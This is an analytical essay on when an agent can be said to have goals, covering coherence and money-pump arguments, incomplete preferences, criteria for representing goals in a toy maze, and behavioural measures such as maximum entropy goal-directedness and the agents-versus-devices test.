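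The usual illustration is a money pump. In an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Give it an apple and 10 pence, and suppose each of these preferences is strong enough for it to pay a penny for the better fruit. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has the apple it started with and 7 pence. After two more rounds it has the apple and a penny. No utility function over fruit fits these choices, because it would need

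$$u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{pear}) > u(\text{quince}) > u(\text{apple}).$$

A utility function over histories easily fits these trades. Perhaps the agent wanted to hold each fruit in turn and was willing to pay 3 pence to do so. Calling the agent incoherent assumes that it cares about fruit and money but not about the order in which it holds the fruit.

There is a good case for modelling learned agents as maximising some utility, because training that scores later outcomes will tend to weed out behaviour that wastes resources by going in circles. *Math for AI safety* similarly argues that competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way. It also names a serious drawback of the classical picture, which assumes that agents have unlimited computing power to update their beliefs exactly and to search an exponentially large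 space of possible futures. And an agent loses nothing to a money pump unless somebody, or something in its environment, offers it the trades.

### Thornley's objection and the replies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem supports the claim about dominated strategies. The theorems people cite for it prove other things. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. They do appear in the complete class theorem, which shows that, under certain conditions, an undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But that theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

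Thornley thinks the argument fails at completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose the runner has no preference between cheese and water. If it is indifferent, adding a crumb to the cheese should make it prefer the cheese. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield consider such preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life.

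There is a money pump for gaps too. The runner swaps a large piece of cheese for water, then swaps the water for a slightly smaller piece of cheese. It does not disprefer what it receives in either swap, yet it ends up with less cheese than it started with. The fruit trader's preferences drove it to accept every trade, but the runner could have refused either swap without going against a preference. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep the water, and no pump of this kind would work on it. Thornley adds that the best money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with gaps.

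Shah replied that theorems of roughly the right sort do exist, and proved a small one. Let $m(x,y)$ be the amount an agent will pay to swap $x$ for $y$. Suppose no series of swaps that ends where it began can cost the agent money overall. Then if $m(x,y) > 0$ and $m(y,z) > 0$, it follows that $m(z,x) < 0$, since otherwise the agent would lose money by swapping $x$ for $y$, $y$ for $z$, and $z$ for $x$. The theorem therefore rules out circular preferences, but it assumes that the agent can name a price for every swap, which implies that its preferences are complete. Shah and Thornley eventually agreed about most of this, but not about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had merely left an assumption unstated.

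*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim precisely, as the conjecture that every undominated strategy in a one-player game maximises expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. The author takes this to follow from the complete class theorem for single-turn games, but there is a counterexample for games of unlimited length. Nature has secretly fixed a whole number. You may refuse to play and get nothing, or count up to a number of your choice. You win a prize unless your number is the secret one, in which case you suffer a loss. Refusing is undominated, because any number you choose might be the secret one, but it never maximises expected utility. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the loss is a million. Whatever probabilities you assign, they add up to 1 over infinitely many numbers, so some number has a probability below one in a million and a half, and choosing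 it has a positive expected value.

This is a problem even for agents without gaps, since winning is clearly better than getting nothing, and getting nothing is clearly better than losing. It is unclear how much this matters for real agents, which never play games of unlimited length. The author does not know whether the conjecture holds for games of bounded length.

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different defence of completeness in *Why Not Subagents?*. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy, while David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and can't swap it directly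 for pepperoni, they are stuck with it, even though both prefer pepperoni.

John and David would do better to sign a contract in advance, in which John sometimes gives up the first veto and David sometimes gives up the second. If they set the odds so that anchovy turns up as often as before, the contract replaces some mushroom with pepperoni. If this happens one time in ten, each gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them. They also list weak points in their argument, including that John and David ignore the future when they judge each trade but consider it when they sign the contract, and that the argument assumes both expect the same trades.

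Sami Petersen answers them in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a rule for agents that plan ahead. The agent considers whole plans, sets aside those its preferences rule out, and also avoids any plan that was strictly worse than another at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule avoids dominated strategies, even under uncertainty. Its preferences need not become complete over time. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick a direction arbitrarily. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it did not prefer hay at the start. Petersen's agent evaluates sequences of trades, so it has less need of a contract than the pizza committee, which votes on one trade at a time. This difference seems to account for much of the disagreement.

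On the evidence so far, Thornley is right that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences. But even if the coherence argument succeeded, it would show only that capable agents are as-if maximisers, which controllers A and B already are.

### Coherence inside the agent

Grace thinks Shah's argument proves less than people take it to. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could still make some behaviours more likely than others. Finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour also doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because Grace takes coherence to be a relation between what an agent does and the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

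Suppose an AI assistant is buying its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, $1 more than the original price. Many utility functions fit this behaviour, including one that values agreeing to offers. But if the assistant internally has preferences for a gym membership, for a better one and for the user to keep their money, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is losing something it values. That gives it a reason to change, which an observer would miss by looking only at a utility function that fits its behaviour.

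Grace compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happily sitting and talking. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off once the argument is over.

Grace also thinks that, through such changes, an agent that will pay anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a price of about twelve. It is very unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as riding a dolphin. Settling on one price also stops the agent working against itself, so it will pursue its aims more effectively. Grace therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directedness, and that few agents would end up like the twitching robot.

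Grace makes no claim about how strong the pressure is. Humans still violate independence, which suggests that it can be weak. AI Impacts lists what an agent would need to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. Designers or competition could do some of this instead.

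All of this requires the agent to have preferences. In the comments on Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objects that Grace never explains what an internal preference is. The closest explanation is a footnote about internal dynamics that tend to favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances, which Ngo considers another description of behaviour. Ngo compares utility to a character's health points in a computer game. Health points are a clear concept within the game and are related to real health, but a surgeon trying to build the artificial liver with the most health points would not know where to start. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a theory of health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agrees, but thinks AI designers are in the surgeon's position.

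In the same discussion, Shah and Grace found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. They distinguish weakly having goals, where some features of outcomes influence some decisions, from strongly having them, where an agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Both accept that coherence may move an agent from the weak condition towards the strong one, but Grace doubts that it has any such effect on an agent with no goals at all. Shah finds little support for the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly.

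The maze controllers fall in different places on this scale. A has no preferences for coherence to act on. C might have circular preferences among foods, and if it could notice the circle and revise its valuations, Grace's account would fit it well. B is harder to place. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to a turn at one junction and 0.6 to a turn at another, although both lead to the same cheese, because it has had less practice at the second. Further training will make B more consistent by bringing the scores together, but B cannot notice the discrepancy itself because it does not record that both turns lead to cheese. Whether its scores are weak preferences or no preferences at all depends on the definition of an internal preference that Ngo asked for.

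## What it takes to represent a goal and reason towards it

Controller C suggests how to meet Ngo's request for a definition: list what C has that A and B lack, and check that each item makes a difference of its own. On that basis, an agent represents a goal and reasons towards it if it meets five conditions:

1. It has an internal state that stands for an outcome, such as cheese.
2. It has information about which actions lead to that outcome.
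3. At the moment of choice, it combines this information with a valuation of the outcome.
4. The result of combining them causes the action.
5. If a prediction or a valuation changes, the agent can combine the new one with everything it had before.

C stores predictions and valuations separately and calculates expected utilities from them, while B stores only the final score for each action. A score of 1 for "left" could come from a guarantee of cheese worth 1 or from a 50% chance of something worth 2, so nothing in B determines which outcome the score is about.

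*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) says that theories of how a mental state gets its content, or what it "stands for", mostly rely on two kinds of principle. Information principles say that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. Use principles say that what a state represents depends on its role in later processing and behaviour. C's cheese state fits both kinds of principle, since it appears in the prediction for whichever arm has held cheese and it sends C towards cheese. B's score for "left" also correlates with cheese, but it would have risen to 1 for any other food worth 1, and B uses it only to compare turns. C can also be wrong about where the cheese is, while B doesn't represent the cheese's location at all.

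| Condition | A (lookup table) | B (cached values) | C (predictions and valuations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state stands for an outcome | No | No, only for past reward | Yes |
| Information about which actions lead to it | No | No | Yes |
| Prediction and valuation combined at the moment of choice | No | No, B compares finished scores | Yes |
| The result causes the action | No result to act on | A comparison causes the turn, but no outcome enters it | Yes |
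| The parts can be recombined | No | No, B has to relearn each score | Yes |

Recombination lets C respond correctly the first time two changes occur together, if it has learned about each separately. If C learns that the cheese and water have swapped places, it turns right to reach the cheese. If they stay put but C stops valuing cheese, it turns right to reach the water. If both changes happen, it turns left, where the water now is. C also has less to relearn than B, and the difference grows with the size of the maze. If ten corridors lead to cheese and C stops valuing it, C revises one valuation, whereas B has to relearn ten scores.

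The other conditions can fail separately too. Shah imagines an agent that predicts the future accurately but ignores its predictions when it acts, so it has the information but lacks the causal link. In people, *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* distinguishes impairments in knowing what an action causes, in valuing the outcome, and in combining the two to make a decision.

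### Criteria from animal learning and machine learning

Psychologists have used similar conditions for decades. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give the two conditions that Daw's lever-pressing rat illustrated, and specify that the animal must want the outcome when it chooses. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a version they proposed in 1990. They hold that we should explain an animal's action by its thoughts only if experiments show that the action results from a desire interacting rationally with an instrumental belief, which is a belief about what the action brings about. We need both because neither a belief nor a desire can help to explain behaviour without the other, as Bennett (1991) observes in *How to read minds in behavior*.

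Heyes and Dickinson's example of behaviour that fails the test is a pigeon that has learned that a small light signals food, and pecks at the light. The experimenters then cancel the food whenever it pecks. The pecking gradually dies out, so the light comes with food again, and the pecking returns. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that animals on such schedules might still believe that approaching gets them food, because they get it often enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson disagree, because the food that restores the pecking arrives when the bird does not peck. The bird seems to have learned that the light predicts food without learning what its own pecking does. It therefore lacks the information about actions that the second condition requires.

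An animal that acts on a desire can still fail such a test. Rats that have learned to work for sugar solution when hungry change their behaviour when thirsty only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rats were not acting on a desire. Heyes and Dickinson also warn against taking well-adapted behaviour as evidence of reasoning. Evolution can make an unreasoned response look rational in an animal's normal surroundings, so experimenters have to change the normal relation between actions and results. Training can likewise make a learned agent's unreasoned responses look rational in the situations it trained on.

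In AI safety, the best-known definition of an optimiser comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. If training produces a network that does this, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching.

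"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective, which the system's own search uses, from the behavioural objective, which is whatever the system appears to optimise. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though it may just give a score of 1 for doing what a bottle cap does. A utility function can be fitted to a twitching robot in the same way. According to the paper, the mesa-objective should predict behaviour in new situations better than the training objective does, because the system computes its behaviour from the mesa-objective.

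Read literally, this definition may include controller B, which searches its possible turns for the one with the highest stored score, depending on whether a table of scores counts as an "objective function". Hubinger and colleagues probably did not mean to include B, because their examples of learned optimisers are more sophisticated and include networks that search a tree of predicted future states. But the definition doesn't require the search to involve predicted outcomes. It may also exclude an agent that wants cheese, knows that left leads to cheese and goes left without considering any alternative. That agent meets the five conditions but hardly searches. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to make a system pursue a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

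In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning in a way that can apply to a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and has no separate component for modelling its world. They require an agent to form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. How the agent makes the predictions doesn't matter. To check these requirements, they train probes to read planned moves from the network's activations, check whether the network drops or improves bad plans, and alter the plans to see whether the agent's moves change to match.

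This is more demanding than means-ends reasoning in one respect, because C's plans are only one turn long. It is less demanding in another, because the aim in Sokoban is always to get the boxes onto the targets, so an agent could evaluate plans with a fixed routine that it could not apply to any other aim. Such an agent would be planning, but we would not know whether its valuation could change independently of its predictions.

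### Format and content

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, also emphasise recombination. Their example is a rat that can collect one large cheese and two small ones, one blue and one pink. The rat has a best route to the large cheese via the blue one, and another via the pink one. Averaging the two routes might take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat instead combines the goals into "get all three", it can work out a new route that does so. Rational behaviour for a combined goal is therefore not generally a blend of the behaviours for its parts.

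Their main proposal is to separate a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists separate syntax from semantics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are roughly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for, because thinking of a dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. In reinforcement learning, they treat reward numbers as part of the form and the resulting preferences among policies as the meaning.

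A result by Andrew Ng and colleagues from 1999 shows how far the form can change while the best behaviour stays the same. Suppose someone who wants to run a marathon in under four hours gives herself a point for every minute by which she beats her previous time. She could collect points for ever by alternating between 250 minutes and 249. If slipping back by a minute also costs a point, each round trip earns nothing and the loophole closes. In general, adding a bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is safe in every environment if it has the form

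$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ gives each state a score and $\gamma$ is the rate at which later rewards lose value. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses along any route add up to the difference between the last score and the first, so detours earn nothing extra. Two agents could thus have very different reward numbers stored inside them and the same goal in Abel and Ho's sense.

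If a goal's meaning is a preference among policies, however, it depends on which environments we consider. If the cheese is always in the left arm of the T-maze, "get the cheese" and "get to the left arm" mean the same thing. Chalmers's approach still distinguishes them, because it treats the content of a goal as a proposition, which we can think of as the set of possible situations in which it is true. "I have cheese" and "I am in the left arm" are true in different possible situations.

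Chalmers also distinguishes a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, though the proposition is the same. An internal state that represents cheese therefore doesn't show that cheese is the network's goal. The state might be part of a prediction, or of a supposition the network is using to work something out. Chalmers notes that probes are better suited to belief-like states, because researchers need to know the right answers to train a probe. They can check whether a box is on a square, but they usually have no independent record of the network's goals.

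The format of the representation matters less. Chalmers argues that a system can have goals and models of the world without sentence-like internal representations, and he counts a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings as such a model. In our maze, a goal might be represented as a label on a food, a marked place on a map or a pattern spread across thousands of units. A researcher who fails to find a goal in one of these formats has not shown that the network has no goal.

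### How deep the distinction goes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that something can have beliefs and desires without any particular internal arrangement. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act on them. If this predicts its behaviour reliably, and better than simpler methods do, it has beliefs and desires in the only sense Dennett thought we need.

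Dennett's chess example comes from *A Cure for the Common Code?*, a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. A programmer remarked that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and would help an opponent, but no such thought was written anywhere in the program. This could happen if a program scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces attack. A queen in the middle of an empty board attacks 27 squares and a knight only 8, so the program will tend to bring out its queen, even though its code contains no instruction to do so.

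Fodor held the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor argued in the 1975 book that our best psychological theories posit a language-like system of mental representations, so we have good reason to think it exists. On this view, beliefs and desires are both relations to mental sentences, and the computations that operate on a sentence determine whether it is believed or desired. Philosophers speak loosely of a "belief box" and a "desire box". C is a tiny version, with "left gives cheese" in one box and the worth of cheese in the other.

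In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replied to the chess example that a thought needs an explicit representation only if it helps cause what the system does. The program represents positions and possible moves, and these representations cause its play. Getting the queen out early is a by-product of that process. This reply seems right about my attacking-squares program, which represents one goal (a high-scoring position) and acts as if it had another (getting the queen out early). If we changed what counts as a high score, the habit with the queen might disappear, but the program contains no queen-first instruction that we could delete.

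Dennett's best answer is that a pattern can be real without being written down anywhere. *Real Patterns* (1991) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. A glider, an arrangement of five live cells, reappears one square along the diagonal every four steps. The rules apply only to cells, but anyone who notices gliders can predict the grid with far less work than computing every cell takes, even if they get small details wrong. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in behaviour, and that if two sets of them capture the pattern equally well, there is no deeper fact about which is correct. A realist such as Fodor thinks there is such a fact, and that it lies in the machinery that produces the behaviour.

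Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further than Dennett and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measure of it only shows how well some formal model fits a system. Much of their case concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still go for the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. Each added detail gives a slightly different goal, and there is no general way to decide which one the mouse has. They think looking inside the system has the same problem. One group of researchers trained a classifier to detect goal-directedness from a network's activations, but they had to assume that networks trained on sparse rewards were the goal-directed ones.

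The problem of detail is less serious when we ask whether an agent has a goal than when we try to say exactly which goal it has. We might never settle whether C's state stands for cheese or for food that smells of cheese, and still establish that C combines that state with a prediction and acts on the result.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) challenges a purely behavioural view of intelligence with an imagined machine. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, and Block imagines programmers listing every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one side talks sensibly. After each sentence it receives, their machine randomly picks a listed string that begins with the conversation so far and types that string's next sentence. It replies sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because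 its programmers thought of every reply in advance. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block's argument also applies to goals. Controller A's table could have an entry for every arrangement of the food and every combination of foods the runner no longer likes. A would then match C in all of those cases without representing an outcome. *Hierarchical Action Control* follows the common practice of calling an action goal-directed if it is demonstrably sensitive to changes in what it causes and in the value of the result. The enlarged table is sensitive to both, so its actions would count as goal-directed.

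One objection is that such a machine could never exist. Block considers an estimate of $10^{1500}$ strings for an hour's conversation, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A's table also grows quickly. With 20 arms that each hold a different food, there are 20! arrangements and $2^{20}$ combinations of foods the runner might no longer like, so the table must cover more than $10^{24}$ situations, while C needs only 20 predictions and 20 valuations. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist is making a claim about what intelligence is. Anyone who excludes the machine by requiring an intelligent system to avoid such rapid growth in the number of cases is putting a condition on internal processing, which concedes Block's point.

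*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers another reply, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. Applied to A, the reply would be that any finite table runs out somewhere, and that its behaviour there would reveal that A is only a table. Block answers this too, on the grounds that people cannot keep up a conversation for ever either, since they die.

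Block allows that intelligent systems can work in different ways. Martians who behaved as we do but processed information differently could be just as intelligent. The argument excludes only some ways of producing the behaviour, and the five conditions are likewise meant to exclude only some.

Block's argument about what a goal is seems to me the stronger one, since a table and a reasoner that matched in every possible case would still differ in how they produced their choices. But that perfect match doesn't matter for predicting learned agents, because nobody observes an agent in every situation. Knowing how an agent works helps us predict what it will do in the situations we haven't observed, as it did with Shah's two noughts-and-crosses players. Dennett could welcome that information too. We can also use storage limits to infer something about how an agent works from its behaviour. An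 agent that copes with far more combinations than it could have stored is probably computing its choices from parts, though we can't tell from its behaviour what the parts are.

### Thermostats, reflexes and prompts

Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70, at least in a generalised sense that does not require a mind. The thermostat compares a reading with a setting that stands for a temperature, and the result turns on the heating. It works just as well if we change the setting. But it has no information about what its action does. If an engineer connects it to an air conditioner instead, it will make a cold room colder and will never correct the error. So it fails the second condition, and its goal is not a represented goal in the sense used here. A device that tried several switches, recorded which one warmed the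 room and used that record to reach whatever temperature we set would come much closer.

A policy can also begin as the product of planning and become a reflex. Rats often hesitate at a junction in a maze and look back and forth, but Dolan and Dayan report that they do this less with experience. Early psychologists thought this showed that the rats had moved from searching a mental map to something more automatic. Suppose C works out its turns every midnight, stores them in a table and follows the table all day. If it stops wanting cheese at noon, it will keep turning left towards the cheese until it rewrites the table that night, and will turn right the next day. Its turns during the day are reflexes, because it combines nothing at the moment of choice. When it rewrites the table at midnight, it is reasoning towards a goal. If it never rewrites the table again, the goal still explains where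 the policy came from but no longer helps produce C's behaviour.

Language models raise a different difficulty, because their goals often come from text. Suppose a user asks a model to book the cheapest flight that lands before noon. The request describes an outcome, but that description alone doesn't meet the first condition. The model must also form an internal state from the text that stands for the outcome. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which can be activated later. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. A model might have the occurrent goal of booking the cheapest flight while the request is in its context, but have only a general disposition to follow requests in its weights. A goal that disappears with the prompt can still be a represented goal,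 as can the goal of a person following an instruction.

Whether a system represents a goal can also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose a program keeps the request in a file and shows it to the model before every step. The file is outside the model but inside the larger agent made up of the model and the program, so it may serve as part of that agent's stored goal.

The words might also produce the behaviour without any reasoning about outcomes. "Cheapest" could trigger a trained routine of sorting by price and clicking on the first result. Asking the model to explain itself may not settle this, because, as Chalmers notes, a model's written reasoning is often an inaccurate account of the processes behind its answers. A better check is to wait until the model has read about all the flights, then change the request from the cheapest flight to the one with the shortest journey.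 If the model picks the right flight from what it has already read, it has combined a new valuation with old information. If it carries on down the list by price, the original request may only have triggered a routine.

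## Inferring goals from observed behaviour

An observer who cannot run experiments, such as changing a request halfway through a task, has only a record of the agent's behaviour from which to judge whether it pursues a goal and, if so, which one. Formal methods exist for both judgements, but each depends on assumptions that the observer cannot check from the record.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

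*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It builds on Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. To calculate the score, we pick a utility function and predict how an agent with that function would act at each level of competence, from always taking the best action, through choosing at random, to always taking the worst. At each level we assume that the agent is otherwise as random as possible (has maximum entropy), so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level. The score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions minus the accuracy of guessing at random.

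For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, the formula is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A_t|}\right)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is what the agent observes at decision $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes and $|A_t|$ is the number of actions available. $\Pi_U$ contains the most random policy for each expected utility that the agent could achieve. For a single decision, these policies have the form

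$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a',s]}}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. As $\beta$ rises, better actions become more likely. If $\beta$ is negative, worse actions are more likely than better ones.

In the T-maze, with cheese worth 1 and water 0.5, the predicted probability of turning left is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta/2})$. Suppose the runner goes left on 80% of its runs. The most accurate prediction is then also 80%, which requires $\beta = 2\ln 4 \approx 2.77$, and the score is

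$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.193.$$

If the runner always goes left, increasing $\beta$ always improves the prediction, which approaches certainty. The score is then $\ln 1 - \ln 0.5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. This means that each turn is twice as probable under the goal hypothesis as under a coin toss. Larger problems offer more chances to see such evidence, so scores from mazes of different sizes are not directly comparable.

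Controllers A, B and C all score 0.693 because the formula uses only the policy, the environment and the utility function, which are the same for all three. A runner that always turned right would also score 0.693 for the same utility function, because a large negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently getting it, though they note that one could give such a runner a negative score instead.

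We often don't know which utility function to try. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. If utility may depend only on which food the runner gets, there are effectively three candidates: preferring cheese, preferring water and being indifferent. The sizes of the utilities don't matter, because $\beta$ adjusts to them.

The score depends heavily on which class of utility functions we allow. If we swap the two foods on half the runs, with the runner watching, controller A scores 0, because no preference between foods predicts its turns better than chance. C scores $\ln 2$, as does the version of B with separate scores for each arrangement. But if utility may also depend on which arm the runner reaches, A scores $\ln 2$ again. If utility may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.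 For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative.

A score for how well a utility function predicts an agent's behaviour can favour a narrower goal than the one the agent was trained on. Experiments showed this in a small grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. The best policy was calculated for goal regions of different sizes. It scored 37.8 for the reward it was designed to maximise when the region was one square long, but only 18.9 when the region was four squares long, because many more policies do well at an easy task. A search for the best-fitting utility function instead gave scores between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

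They also prove that if a policy influences a result only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the result. In the original T-maze, the runner's turn affects which food it gets only through the arm it ends up in, so its score for arms must be at least as high as its score for foods. We therefore cannot use the scores to show that it wants cheese rather than the left arm.

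### Agent or device

A random policy is a weak rival. A robot that turns right at every wall is far from random, but we don't need a goal to explain it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. A "device" is a rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" is a utility function plus some tendency to make mistakes while pursuing it. They start by giving the two descriptions equal probability and update with Bayes' rule:

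$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over possible agents, and $M_d$ is the same for possible devices.

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" compares two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an agent that wants one of the balloons, or a device that reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle walked in circles for 25 steps, the device description was almost certain. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever get there. When the triangle set off for one balloon and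 then turned towards another, the agent description was more probable only if the agent's goal could change.

We can apply the same formulas to the T-maze. Every run looks the same to the runner, so a device turns left with a fixed probability, and the formulas treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. An agent wants either cheese or water and goes the wrong way with some probability, which the formulas treat in the same way. The probability of $n$ left turns in a row is $1/(n+1)$ under both descriptions, so the probability that the runner is an agent stays at 50%, however many left turns we see.

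The test becomes informative if we move the foods around in view of the runner. Suppose the runner gets the cheese on all of 20 runs, ten with each arrangement. If we describe the runner as a device, we now need a separate probability for each arrangement, so the record has a probability of $1/11 \times 1/11 = 1/121$. If we describe it as an agent, one goal covers both arrangements, so the probability is $1/21$. The agent description is then about 85% likely. But the same figure applies to C and to the version of B that stores a score for each arrangement.

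Orseau and colleagues did not design their test to detect means-ends reasoning. The policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is one of their examples, and it can play at a high level without searching ahead. They think there is a strong case for describing the network as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's weights.

The result also depends on how the observer weighs devices against one another. One natural choice is to give more weight to devices with shorter programs. But a program that contains a goal and a planning routine is itself a device, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed the length of the planning routine. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to run. Almost everything may then look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for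 the time spent planning. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Most of Rajcic and Søgaard's criticisms of behavioural measures target maximum entropy goal-directedness. They begin with goals that an agent cannot influence. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every strategy for getting cheese is equally good, so wandering looks the same as pursuing the cheese as well as possible. They conclude that any agent would count as directed towards anything outside its influence.

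MacDermott and colleagues can answer this objection. In a maze with no cheese, every policy earns the same expected utility, and the most random policy that earns it is the uniform one. That policy predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score possible in that maze, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. This result seems harmless if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend. A hungry mouse searching the maze may well want cheese, but it scores 0 because nothing it does there can affect whether it gets any.

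The same answer applies to a stone said to want cheese, since a stone has only one thing it can do, and to a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about the mouse, because its choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But the proof requires only that the expected utilities be equal. If the mouse prefers one route into the hole, utility also depends on the route, and we are scoring a different goal.

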